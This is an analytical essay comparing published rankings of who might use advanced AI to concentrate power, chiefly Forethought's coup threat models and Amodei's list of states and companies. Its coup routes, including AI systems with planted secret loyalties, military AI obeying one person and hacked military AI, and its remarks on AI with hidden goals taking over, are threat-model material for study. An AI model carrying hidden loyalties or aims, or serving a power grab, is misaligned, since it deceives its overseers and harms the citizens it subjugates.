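# Who Is Most Likely to Misuse Advanced AI for Power: Published Rankings and the Factors They Weigh

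## What a ranking of likely misusers measures

AI-enabled power concentration is a large shift of political, military or economic control to a few people or organisations, made possible by AI. People who study it disagree about whom to fear. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and two co-authors name heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects (the companies or government programmes that build the most capable systems). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts the Chinese Communist Party first in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In *Artificial Power* (2025), written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, Brennan, Kak and Myers West see the main danger in large US technology firms and the people who run them.

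These three rankings address overlapping but different questions. Davidson and co-authors were concerned with the illegitimate takeover of a state, Amodei with an autocracy that nobody could overthrow, and Brennan and colleagues with a few firms reshaping markets and public institutions to suit themselves. The rankings differ partly because the authors disagree about the world and partly because they were trying to prevent different events.

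### What counts as concentrating power

Definitions of power usually start from the sociologist Max Weber, who thought of it as the chance of getting one's way despite resistance. Stead and Hobbs adopt a version of this in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026). *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a paper on how to measure power over AI, adds two later ideas: the ability to keep a question off the agenda and the ability to shape what people want. The choice of definition affects who looks dangerous. An author who thinks about overcoming resistance will look at armies and police, and so mostly at states, while one who counts shaping what people want will worry sooner about a company whose chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people.

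Sources also differ widely on how severe a concentration of power must be to count. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, sets a low threshold, which is met when AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or can use powerful systems, and inequality grows. One comment in the study cites as evidence that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, by now mainly AI companies, make up 38% of the index. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for cases where AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to disempower most people severely, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets a still higher threshold, at which a handful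 of people make all the important decisions about the future. By that standard, even a takeover of the world's most powerful government would only be a step on the way. A company with an enormous market share could therefore top a list that uses the lowest threshold and be absent from one that uses the highest.

Even under a single definition, power can concentrate in very different ways. One way is to seize it, which means taking control that one did not have. The classic case is the military coup. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson describes a general who sends battalions to occupy important buildings, announces victory over the radio, and wins because nobody visibly resists. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so there is historical evidence to reason from, though almost none of it comes from mature democracies.

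Entrenching power means making a position one already holds harder to lose. The gradual form is backsliding, in which a leader in office works within the political system to remove the checks on that office. At its extreme, backsliding ends in what Davidson calls an executive coup by a sitting head of state, so the line between entrenching power and seizing it is blurred. A ruling party in a one-party state has little left to seize at home, but AI might let it keep power permanently. Amodei argues that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be.

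Market or cultural dominance need not involve an illegal act. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Cultural dominance is harder to measure. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power among states, businesses, people and AI, distinguishes the power to select what passes for fact from the power to influence how people interpret those facts, and treats physical force as separate from both. A firm could have a great deal of influence over facts and their interpretation without having any armed force.

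Dominance can still lead to a seizure of power. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cites the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases in which companies captured the state or took on some of its functions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a mechanism by which a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger if the growth rate keeps rising, even when every company or country is on the same growth path. 80,000 Hours expects takeovers, wealth and control of information to reinforce one another, and reports that the experts it consulted disagree about which matters most. A market study can therefore be relevant to the risk of a takeover, but inferring that risk from market shares requires a further argument.

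### Trying, succeeding and doing harm

"Most dangerous" can mean most likely to try, most likely to succeed, or most harmful after succeeding. A full estimate would multiply the chance of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds and by the resulting harm. Authors seldom separate these three factors. Forethought names the people "most likely" to stage a coup, which is a claim about probability. Amodei's list is "in order of severity", but his reasons for each placement concern capability and past conduct as much as the size of the harm.

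Ranking actors by how likely they are to misuse AI could give a different order from ranking them by how much harm they could do. A coup in a small country with no AI industry might be fairly likely but have fairly limited effects on the rest of the world. Forethought warns that a coup in the country leading AI development could eventually give its leaders control over everyone else too, so it might deserve more worry even if it is much less likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, argues that concentration of power does not by itself establish catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

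How likely someone is to try to seize power also depends on how likely they are to succeed. Forethought suggests that many actors may be opportunists who would try only if seizing power became easy. If that is right, a ranking based on who looks ambitious today will miss people who would become ambitious only once they had the opportunity.

Terrorists and lone attackers are prominent in other discussions of AI misuse but get little attention here. Amodei explains this by arguing that weak actors can cause destruction wherever attack is much easier than defence, whereas seizing power takes enough strength to overcome everyone else. That points to actors who are already powerful or who are closest to the AI.

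### Stated orders, implied orders and the thing ranked

An explicit ranking, such as Amodei's, puts named actors or kinds of actor in order of threat. An implied ranking is an unstated order that readers can infer from what a text analyses, warns of or plans against. *Artificial Power* is a fair example, since it directs most of its analysis and nearly all of its remedies at one industry. Forethought ranks its candidates only in part. It lists three kinds in no particular order, but says that leaders inside AI projects present the greatest risk on one route to a coup, building AI systems with hidden loyalties.

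Implied rankings call for caution because the attention authors give an actor is a poor measure of how likely that actor is to misuse AI. Authors may write more about an actor because they know it well or think they can influence it. Stories are especially easy to over-read. 80,000 Hours illustrates its concerns with a fictional US company whose executives come to steer the government's decisions, and adds that it had no real-world actors in mind. The story doesn't show that 80,000 Hours ranks company executives above presidents.

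Every ranking also has a unit of analysis, such as a person, an office, a company, a party, a state or a class. "The United States" is the entry most likely to mislead, because it can mean a president, an agency such as the Pentagon, a company such as OpenAI, or the whole state acting abroad. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a president with exclusive access to hacking tools takes over the military's AI systems and disbands the legislature. In another, the head of a government AI project surrounds the White House with robots that secretly answer to him. In a third, a chief executive whose company the government is trying to break up sends thousands of drones to patrol the capital. All three could happen in the same country, among people who are rivals, but a list of countries would cover them with a single entry.

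A ranking also depends on how broad its categories are. A broad category combines the chances of everyone in it, so "AI companies" will tend to rank above any particular chief executive even if nobody in the category has become more dangerous. Amodei's list mixes a party, types of state and companies, which makes its positions hard to compare. Restraining one group can also make a power grab by another easier. 80,000 Hours points out that more government oversight of AI companies might do this for officials while making a power grab by a company harder.

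### Access, intent, checks and severity

Four factors do most of the work in these arguments, whatever words the authors use for them.

Access is how much control an actor has over the most capable AI systems and the computing power they need. It is the easiest of the four factors to observe, but it can change quickly. Stead and Hobbs allow for a lead that builds gradually, a lead that opens fast once AI begins to improve itself, and control that changes hands suddenly through hacking, planted loyalties, or seizure by policy or force. A head of state with no data centre might therefore acquire one by decree. Within an organisation, Forethought expects that executives or senior officials could demand the strongest capabilities for themselves, while automation leaves fewer employees with access.

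Intent means that an actor wants, or would accept, power without accountability. Nobody can observe it directly, so Amodei uses a history of repression as a stand-in. This works tolerably well for governments with long records but hardly at all for a ten-year-old company.

Checks are the laws, institutions, rivals and people able to stop an actor. AI matters here largely because it might let an actor do without the people. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, as Forethought observes, and AI systems loyal to one person could replace all of them. Some checks are now built into the AI itself. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how much language models help users who seek to shift power, cites an Anthropic policy that prohibits assisting the illegitimate concentration of power. Such rules restrain ordinary customers better than they restrain an AI company's leaders, since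 a chief executive might be able to demand a version of the model without them.

Severity is how much harm would follow if the actor succeeded, including how far its control would extend and how long it would last. A ruler whose AI systems kept enforcing the same goals after the ruler's death would score very high.

Roughly, intent affects whether an actor tries to misuse AI, and access and checks affect whether the attempt works. Amodei's criteria match these factors only loosely. He considers access to AI, existing political power and a history of repression, and existing political power could count as a route to access, a sign of weak checks, or both.

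### An invented example

Two people can agree on every fact about the candidates and still rank them differently. The example below uses made-up scores for three imaginary actors on access, intent and weakness of checks, from 1 to 5, with 5 the most worrying. It leaves out severity.

| Imaginary actor | Access | Intent | Weakness of checks | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
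|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign autocracy | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Elected head of state | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Company leader | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Each total is the sum of the scores multiplied by their weights. Under the access-heavy weights, the company leader ranks first with a total of 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.0. If the weight shifts towards intent and checks, the autocracy leads comfortably. When intent and checks share the remaining weight equally, the company leader ranks above the autocracy only if access carries more than about 56% of the total weight.

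The company leader scores at least as high as the elected head of state on every factor, so no choice of weights puts the head of state first. Anyone who fears the head of state more has to dispute the scores, perhaps by arguing that a president could commandeer the company's systems or that the courts no longer restrain the presidency. Some disagreements between published rankings may also be about scores, and changing the weights would not settle them.

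The sum only illustrates weighting. It is a flawed model of danger because a high score on one factor can make up for a score near zero on another, so an actor with no usable AI could still rank high on malice alone. Few published texts calculate anything, and *The AI Power Disparity Index* shows how far off a serious calculation is. It proposes a composite measure of the power that different groups hold over AI, following a ten-step handbook from the OECD and the Joint Research Centre. The paper concentrates on step one, the theoretical framework, while weighting and aggregation come at step six. It also repeats a caution from earlier research that common mistakes include measuring power as a single number and reducing it to resources such as money.

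## Threat models of AI-enabled coups

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how someone could bring about a particular harm. In an April 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe threat models for AI-enabled coups, in which one person or a small group uses advanced AI to take control of a state illegitimately. Their unranked list of people who might attempt such a coup consists of leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, all included almost entirely because of their positions.

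These threat models concern AI far more capable than anything that existed when they were written. It would beat the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computer systems, and it could run robots that replace soldiers. As a rough estimate, the largest AI company might have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030, while estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion AI workers of human ability. They would work around the clock, almost five times the hours of an average American worker, and so match 5 million to 50 billion people. This range is too wide to be much of a forecast, but even its low end equals a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who work full-time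 in research and development worldwide, and one company would control it.

### Which actor each risk factor favours

The report is organised around three risk factors. One is singular loyalty, meaning that AI systems openly obey a single leader. This favours heads of state, who can ask for it in public. A president who commands the armed forces can say that military robots should follow presidential orders, as drones do now, and can cite a foreign threat as a reason to hurry. Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit presidential control of the military, but that its text doesn't provide for robot armies, so he couldn't be confident that a personally loyal one would be illegal under it.

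In an interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson said the danger grows sharply only when AI replaces soldiers and officials instead of assisting them. Even then, the whole army wouldn't have to obey. Forethought notes that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if a tenth of a military's AI systems supported it and the rest did nothing.

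Company leaders gain the most from AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve the institution that uses them while working for someone else. These leaders would need the secrecy because they can't openly claim command of the army. As heads of the organisation that builds the AI, they also have the best chance of influencing it unobserved, particularly once AI has replaced the employees who might have noticed and objected. A president would rarely need secret loyalties unless the government ran the AI project and officials effectively became its executives.

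There was little evidence for secret loyalties when Forethought wrote about them. Researchers had trained AI models to deceive users about their intentions, but Forethought calls this deception basic and easy to discover. Davidson still takes the risk seriously. Many people worry that AI might accidentally come to hide goals of its own, and he argues that hidden goals are more likely when someone is working hard to create them.

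The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Company leaders start with it because their organisations build the systems, whereas a head of state would have to intervene in development to get it. The authors expect access to narrow because the cost of building a frontier system was multiplying by about 2.5 each year, and because a small lead could become a huge one after AI takes over AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would deliver three years' worth of progress in the first four months after that point. The authors consider the case against narrowing weaker, but give evidence for it in a footnote. The most expensive models came from four groups between 2000 and 2020 and from more than twenty after 2020, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came close to the frontier with relatively little computing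 power.

The case for fearing company leaders is strongest if one company gets far ahead of the others. If many companies had similar AI, they could check one another's systems for secret loyalties, and no chief executive would have much of an edge. A president could still order the government to adopt AI that obeys the president, and Davidson said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast that it wouldn't matter if there were a hundred AI companies. So anyone who expects close competition has a reason to rank heads of state above company leaders.

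No risk factor particularly favours military officials. They help choose the army's AI systems, and a few might hold clearances for the strongest hacking tools, but a head of state can usually overrule them. Their role is clearer in the routes to a coup that the paper describes.

| Route to a coup | Who could use it | Must the military already rely on autonomous AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI obeys one person, even when the orders are illegal | Head of state or senior officer | Yes |
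| Military AI has a secret loyalty | Someone outside the chain of command, most likely an AI executive | Yes |
| Hacking of military AI | Whoever has far better hacking AI than everyone else, such as a president and a few senior officials | Yes |
| Rapid, secret build-up of new forces | Head of state or senior officer through procurement, or an AI executive through control of industry | No |
| Conventional coup or backsliding with help from AI | Head of state or senior officers | No |

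### A president's coup and a chief executive's coup

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state brings all frontier AI development into a new government agency on grounds of national security. The leader keeps personal access to a huge AI workforce skilled in persuasion, political strategy and law, and the ruling party wins landslide victories with precisely targeted messages. AI then helps the leader watch the population and bring selective lawsuits against opponents. After staging a cyberattack and blaming it on a foreign power, the leader invokes emergency powers. Eventually so few checks remain that the leader can dissolve and replace the legislature without meaningful opposition.

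Most of this is familiar democratic backsliding at greater speed, but it is doubtful that it could happen much faster in the United States. Davidson acknowledged in an interview with 80,000 Hours that changing the Constitution takes supermajorities in Congress and the agreement of the states, and that senators face re-election only every six years. Even great electoral success would therefore take a long time to produce full control. He also doubts that AI will be able to convince any person of any claim, and he does not mainly expect superhuman political strategy. A president who stalled partway might push through careless automation of the military and then take full control by force. If so, the president's route may depend on robots as much as the company leader's does.

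The company leader's scenario, which ends with drones patrolling the capital, starts when a company's AI fully automates AI development. The systems then automate other mental work and later physical work, replace all the company's employees, and develop years' worth of new technology in months. The company takes in trillions of dollars and builds a vast base of factories and general-purpose robots. The chief executive turns the robots to making drones only when the government tries to break up the company. Everything the company does before then might be legal, and a growing economy might make it popular. The authors find this more plausible than a chief executive who sets out to build a secret army from the start. They add that antitrust cases often last years, and the company could become too strong to break up in that time.

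On AXRP, Davidson compared a coup by a company whose AI is secretly loyal to it with one by a president who openly demands loyal AI. He noted that the company already has the AI but, unlike the president, has to hide the loyalty. Someone could discover it years later if they invented a better test and still had a copy of the system to try it on. Secretly controlling an army would also be difficult because an army has hundreds of different systems, and military contractors might spot flaws in the designs.

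Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested another reason for hope. A company that can give its AI a secret loyalty should worry that the AI has secret aims of its own, in which case a coup would put the AI in charge. Executives of AI companies already live comfortably, he argued, so a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe might be enough to deter them. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company might have much better tests than outsiders do, and if it was already prepared to sell the system widely, it had presumably accepted the risk. But he conceded that a plotter would want to spread the AI faster than a company otherwise would, which would give executives who worried about misaligned AI a reason to hold back. The same worry ought to deter a president from giving the AI control of an army, so it does little to show whether executives or presidents are more likely to attempt a coup.

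Heads of state and company leaders might also work together. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, suggested that the strongest contender would be a political group allied with the company that makes the leading AI, and Davidson agreed. The politicians would bring legitimacy, the company would bring money, and the AI would do the work. A ranking that lists heads of state and company leaders separately can understate this danger, because neither may be able to stage a coup alone.

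### A list without motives

In its first footnote, Forethought's report makes no claim about how common it is for people to want to seize power with AI, and says the threat deserves a response despite that uncertainty. Its list therefore gives almost no weight to intent and depends almost entirely on access and checks, so a president devoted to the constitution ranks the same as one who despises it.

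This approach makes sense for people who design safeguards, because a rule about military robots has to hold whoever wins the next election. It also suits Davidson's wish to avoid a debate in which everyone points at individuals. It is less useful for predicting whether a particular person will attempt a coup, because two readers could accept the whole analysis and still disagree about a given president or chief executive.

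In interviews, Davidson does discuss motives. Wiblin suggested to him that nobody seems to have seriously attempted a coup in the United States for a very long time, and that people in countries like it may have no inclination to try. Davidson answered, in line with the report's point about opportunists, that people tend not to dwell on crimes they couldn't get away with. He pictures a powerful person who doesn't plan a coup at the outset but keeps seeking more power, always with a justification, and discovers late in the process that total control is within reach.

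The two men discussed Volkswagen as an example of such gradual wrongdoing. Its engineers designed software that made its cars run cleanly during official tests and pollute more on the road. Many employees took part in this plainly illegal scheme, which is some evidence that conscience and the fear of exposure don't always stop corporate wrongdoing, although cheating on emissions is far less extreme than overthrowing a government. Davidson said on AXRP that he thought AI company leaders were quite likely to use their systems to gain somewhat more influence, and he accused Elon Musk of altering the instructions of the chatbot Grok to promote political views Musk likes. He was much less sure that any executive would do something egregious.

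### What past coups can and can't show

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that about 400 coups were attempted in the second half of the twentieth century, so the 200 or more that succeeded are around half. The record shows that people do attempt coups when they see a chance, but the success rate is a poor guide to how a randomly chosen plotter would fare, because most of those who expected to fail never tried.

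This history is stronger evidence for some of the three candidates than for others. Davidson describes the 200 successes as military coups, so they are most relevant to military officials, who get the least attention in his interviews. For heads of state, the relevant record is democratic backsliding, and his main examples are Venezuela and Hungary. Neither record applies straightforwardly to a country such as the United States. Coups have mostly happened in states that mix democracy with autocracy. In mature democracies, soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, but Forethought expects military AI to weaken this protection. If that is right, the rarity of past coups in mature democracies is little reassurance about future ones. The worldwide coup rate wouldn't be a usable estimate either, because it comes from weaker states where human soldiers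 decided the outcome.

Company leaders have no comparable record. Davidson isn't aware of any private group that developed a new technology and then used it to seize a country. His closest precedents are rich American companies in very poor countries, such as the fruit company that arranged a coup in a "banana republic", which still needed somebody else's soldiers. Filan raised arms manufacturers, which make fighter planes but, as far as Davidson knows, have never staged a coup. Davidson's explanation was that manufacturers don't command the soldiers who use their weapons, and that governments buy from several suppliers, which would all have to collude. But autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company could end up supplying the technology behind all the weapons.

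The absence of corporate coups is therefore weak evidence that they will never happen, because the conditions that prevented them may not last. But it means the case against company leaders rests entirely on predictions about technology, while the case against the other two also rests on history. A reader who trusts track records more than forecasts could reasonably rank company leaders last of the three, and ranking them equally requires a lot of confidence in the forecast.

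### The 10% estimate

The Cognitive Revolution introduced its repost of Tom Davidson's interview with an estimate of roughly a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. The number comes from the original Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). When the host, Gus Docker, asked about the risk over that period, Davidson guessed "10% or something", and about 2% if one ignored AI and considered only existing political trends. He added that he was thinking about the United States, which the repost's introduction doesn't mention. When Docker asked about the next five years, Davidson said there was a risk but gave no number.

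Three weeks later he gave the same figure for the United States on AXRP, this time without specifying a period, and called it "very made up". He reasoned that a coup would have to get past perhaps two unlikely steps, each with a chance of around 40%. That gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, which he treated as close enough to 10%. He then said the figure should perhaps be higher, since a coup could come from either a company or the president. If each route had a 16% chance and the two were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be 1 − 0.84² ≈ 29%, almost three times his estimate. He had declined to give 80,000 Hours a percentage, saying only that he couldn't confidently put the risk below 1%.

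Davidson's 10% estimate is best read as a statement that the risk is too large to ignore. He never divides it between presidents and company leaders, so it can't be used to rank them. When he explained the estimate to Docker, he said that companies were unconstrained and the executive branch poorly constrained, and called these "the key threat actors". He did not mention military officials in that answer, although they are one of the three main risks in the report.

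### Why the focus is on the United States

The United States wouldn't come first in a ranking based on probability alone. On AXRP, Davidson said China and Russia were at "very large risk" of an executive coup because their leaders have already completed half or more of the steps. In China, the result might be better described as making the existing system permanent than as a coup. He told 80,000 Hours that the Chinese Communist Party still lacks absolute control because it depends on soldiers and workers. Senior party members would also have reasons to resist AI that let one leader do without them.

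Davidson concentrates on the United States because it leads in AI, so the risk could appear there first, and because a coup there would have such large consequences. His best guess is that someone who wanted to rule the world would do well to seize the United States first. He supports this with an analysis by the researcher Carl Shulman, in which the share of world output held by Britain and its empire rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, helped by Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution. The United States already has about 25%, so its share can't grow eightfold, but the ratio of its output to everyone else's could. Britain's ratio rose about 8.6 times, from 1:99 to 8:92. The same increase would take the American ratio from 25:75 to about 2.9:1, or roughly 74% of the world economy. The analogy is loose, since Britain's rise took four centuries and involved much conquest, but it shows why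 the severity of a coup can outweigh its probability in Davidson's choice of country.

Forethought's report gives less attention to foreign adversaries. It says a rival state might use spies or hackers to plant secret loyalties in another country's AI, but describes an executive at a leading AI project as the more likely beneficiary. China also matters to the report's argument as a competitor, because fear of falling behind it could lead the US military to deploy AI before the safeguards are ready. The United States could itself be the foreign power behind a coup. Davidson told Docker that the US might sell India AI systems secretly loyal to American interests, or give chosen Indian politicians exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

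### Whether anyone would stop it

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that people will see the danger coming. Power is widely spread today, and nearly everyone who holds some of it would lose from a coup, including most employees of an AI company. They can insist on safeguards while they still have the power to. He told 80,000 Hours that for this reason a coup probably won't happen. He still worries that the warning signs will be ambiguous and that some powerful people will have an interest in dismissing them. Secret loyalties might also be in place before most people start looking for them.

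A human coup that relies on AI could make it easier for AI itself to take over. Since most people would oppose the plan, the coup's leader would have to give AI systems enormous power with hardly anyone to supervise them, and systems with aims of their own could use that power to pursue them. This risk matters even to people who fear an AI takeover far more than a human one, some of whom might see a human coup as the lesser evil if it ended reckless competition between AI companies. Many safeguards, such as independent audits for hidden aims, would help against both dangers.

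A cynical president who believes that AI executives might stage a coup also has a strong reason to put loyal allies in charge of their companies. The stated aim would be to restrain the executives, but the president would also be in a stronger position to seize power. Forethought therefore advises governments against merging AI development into a single project unless other risks make it necessary. Davidson told AXRP that a very carefully designed central project could still be safer than the situation in 2025, when he thought almost nothing constrained the companies or a president who made demands of them. He would prefer several competing projects under strict regulation.

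## Amodei's ordered list of states and companies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on his website in January 2026, Amodei ranks the actors who worry him and treats their past conduct as a reason for concern. He puts the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first, followed by "democracies competitive in AI", "non-democratic countries with large datacenters" and finally AI companies. Forethought, by contrast, did not rank its three candidates and set their motives aside.

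Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," meaning millions of copies of a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Whoever controlled it might build swarms of armed drones, read all the world's electronic communications, tailor propaganda to each citizen over years, and get superb strategic advice. He fears that a government could use these tools to make itself almost impossible to overthrow, and that one country could use them to dominate all the others. He says early on that he doesn't mean to convey how likely any of this is, so the order of his list isn't a forecast.

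The table sorts his reasons by factor.

| Actor | Access | Intent | Checks | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | Second to the US in AI and the likeliest to overtake it | Surveillance state, repression of the Uyghurs, suspected propaganda through TikTok | Autocracy in which citizens have no voice | Clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarian rule, plus exports of surveillance technology |
| Democracies competitive in AI | Include the current leader, the US | Legitimate defensive aims, with potential for abuse | Legal safeguards, which AI could bypass and which are eroding in some countries | Could turn an AI army on their own people |
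| Non-democratic countries with large data centres | Could seize data centres and run frontier AI, but not develop it | Mostly less repressive than China | Weaker democratic institutions | Less than China, because they can't advance the frontier |
| AI companies | Train the models, control data centres, reach huge numbers of users | No reason given | Most of the necessary steps would be illegal or very suspicious | Could brainwash their users |

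None of Amodei's three criteria (access to AI, existing political power and a history of repression) produces his order alone. Ranking by access alone would put democracies first, because the United States leads in AI, and would put companies above countries that only host data centres. The deciding factor changes from one rank to the next. The Chinese Communist Party ranks above democracies because of its record of repression and the lack of checks on it. Democracies rank above the countries with data centres because they build frontier AI, and those countries seem to rank above companies because they are states.

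### The party in first place

Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines near-frontier AI, autocratic rule and a working system of high-tech surveillance. Every other actor he considers lacks at least one of these. The United States has better AI, but it has elections and courts. North Korea is more repressive than China but has no significant AI industry. Other autocracies have large data centres but no companies that produce frontier models. Although he joins his criteria with "or", he reasons as if they multiply, so a terrible human rights record doesn't make up for a lack of AI. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarian rule may be the default outcome within China.

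The party's access is the least certain part of this case. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) puts the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The gap in chips is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese manufacturer Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese models remain close because of talented researchers, smuggled chips, data centres abroad, and distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The party's first place therefore depends partly on a prediction that China will keep up despite its shortage of chips.

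It also depends on whether the party controls what Chinese companies build. Anthropic's paper argues that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself, the party would have had first access to it. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, sees some validity in this claim, because Chinese regulations might require labs to report the software vulnerabilities they find to the government. But he cites a study that found it unclear whom the rules cover and doubtful that the responsible ministry could handle all the reports. These doubts are only slightly reassuring, since a one-party state could presumably just order a lab to hand over its model.

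Ding objects more broadly that good models take a long time to become national power, whereas Anthropic expects new military capabilities to reach the field within weeks. Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly by improving communications, transport and logistics, and he notes that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. He concedes that AI might spread faster if it can improve itself. Even so, when three OpenAI engineers built a product entirely from AI-written code, their team spent every Friday for a while cleaning up bad output.

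His evidence is a good reason to doubt that China would gain military superiority overnight. Electricity is an imperfect precedent, though, because AI can do some of the work of adapting an organisation to use it. Slow adoption also matters less for repression at home, because Chinese security agencies already use AI surveillance on a large scale.

### Autocracy or aggression

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* rejects the basis of the ranking, arguing that how autocratically a country governs itself doesn't show whether it threatens other countries. Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to be the main victims of the party's AI. The magazine argues that anyone worried about which country gets AI weapons first should ask which countries are aggressive, and it considers the United States far more dangerous than China by that measure. Its evidence includes the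 Vietnam War, the overthrow of foreign governments, the wars that followed the September 11 attacks, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threat to take Greenland by force.

The best reply is that Amodei's list also covers what governments do to their own people. He describes a world like *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which several powers have comparable AI, none can defeat the others, and each represses its own population. More than a billion people live in China, and a government they could never remove would be a catastrophe even if it left its neighbours alone.

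That reply doesn't help with Amodei's other fear, that one country will use AI to dominate the rest. To support that fear, he needs evidence of what the Chinese Communist Party would do abroad, and his essay offers little beyond TikTok and the export of surveillance technology. Anthropic adds that the party hacks governments and companies around the world and that its army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. These activities reach beyond China's borders but fall far short of conquest. Democracies could do similar things, and Amodei wants their intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

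The effect of the surveillance exports is also disputed. In ChinAI, Ding quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese-style internet infrastructure would increase repression by governments that haven't already embraced authoritarianism. Anthropic mainly claims that existing autocrats have become better at stifling dissent, so both could be right.

A defender of Amodei could add that China's relative restraint abroad is weak evidence about what it would do with an overwhelming advantage, because it has never had one. The United States has had a large military advantage over most countries for decades. It has often used force, as Current Affairs says, but its leaders also answer to voters and courts. These checks protect Americans much better than foreigners, who can't vote in American elections. A Uyghur in Xinjiang has good reason to rank the Chinese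 Communist Party first, while a Venezuelan or a Greenlander might reasonably rank the United States first. Amodei's single list combines a ranking of threats to a government's own citizens with a ranking of threats to other countries. The party's place is secure in the first ranking but needs much more support in the second.

Current Affairs also faults him for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country arms for defence, others see a threat and arm in response, and all end up less safe. This is an objection to his remedy more than to his ranking, since an arms race could be the wrong response even if the party is the worst actor on the list.

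### Democracies in second place

Amodei compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. Democracies have safeguards that stop soldiers and spies from turning on citizens. His American examples are the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the use of the military in domestic law enforcement. He says AI weakens these safeguards because so few people are needed to operate AI tools. He also says that safeguards are eroding in some democracies, but doesn't name any.

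Other protections may never have covered what AI makes possible. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation in public places. Nobody could sort through that much speech before, but AI could transcribe it all and work out how loyal each citizen was. Platformer, in an article linking Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon to the essay, described a wider gap, with essentially no federal laws on military AI. If so, permission for all lawful uses would allow almost any military use.

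These gaps matter for the ranking because Amodei places democracies below the Chinese Communist Party mainly on account of their checks. The United States already has the best AI, so a reader who thought its checks had failed could accept all of Amodei's criteria and still rank it first.

### Should companies rank higher?

Amodei, who finds this awkward to say as a chief executive, thinks AI companies have nearly everything an AI autocracy would need but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. This is a fairly good reason to rank them below the Chinese and American governments, since a government can take over a company's data centres by law or by force, and the company has no army to take over the government.

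This is a weaker reason to rank AI companies below non-democratic countries with large data centres. Companies from democracies often build those data centres, so the governments would have to seize them first, and even then they couldn't develop new models. Amodei says in a footnote that such data centres pose little risk unless they are very large, and that building them might help democracies compete with China. An AI company already controls large data centres and can also train the next model. These governments have police, courts and a territory where they make the law. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei predicts that AI will probably become any nation's dominant source of military and economic power. If so, it's odd to give so much weight to the older kinds of power when comparing these governments with companies.

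Forethought's threat models also suggest that a company might soon have armed force. But the routes to a company coup are still speculative, whereas governments already have police and soldiers, which supports Amodei's order for now.

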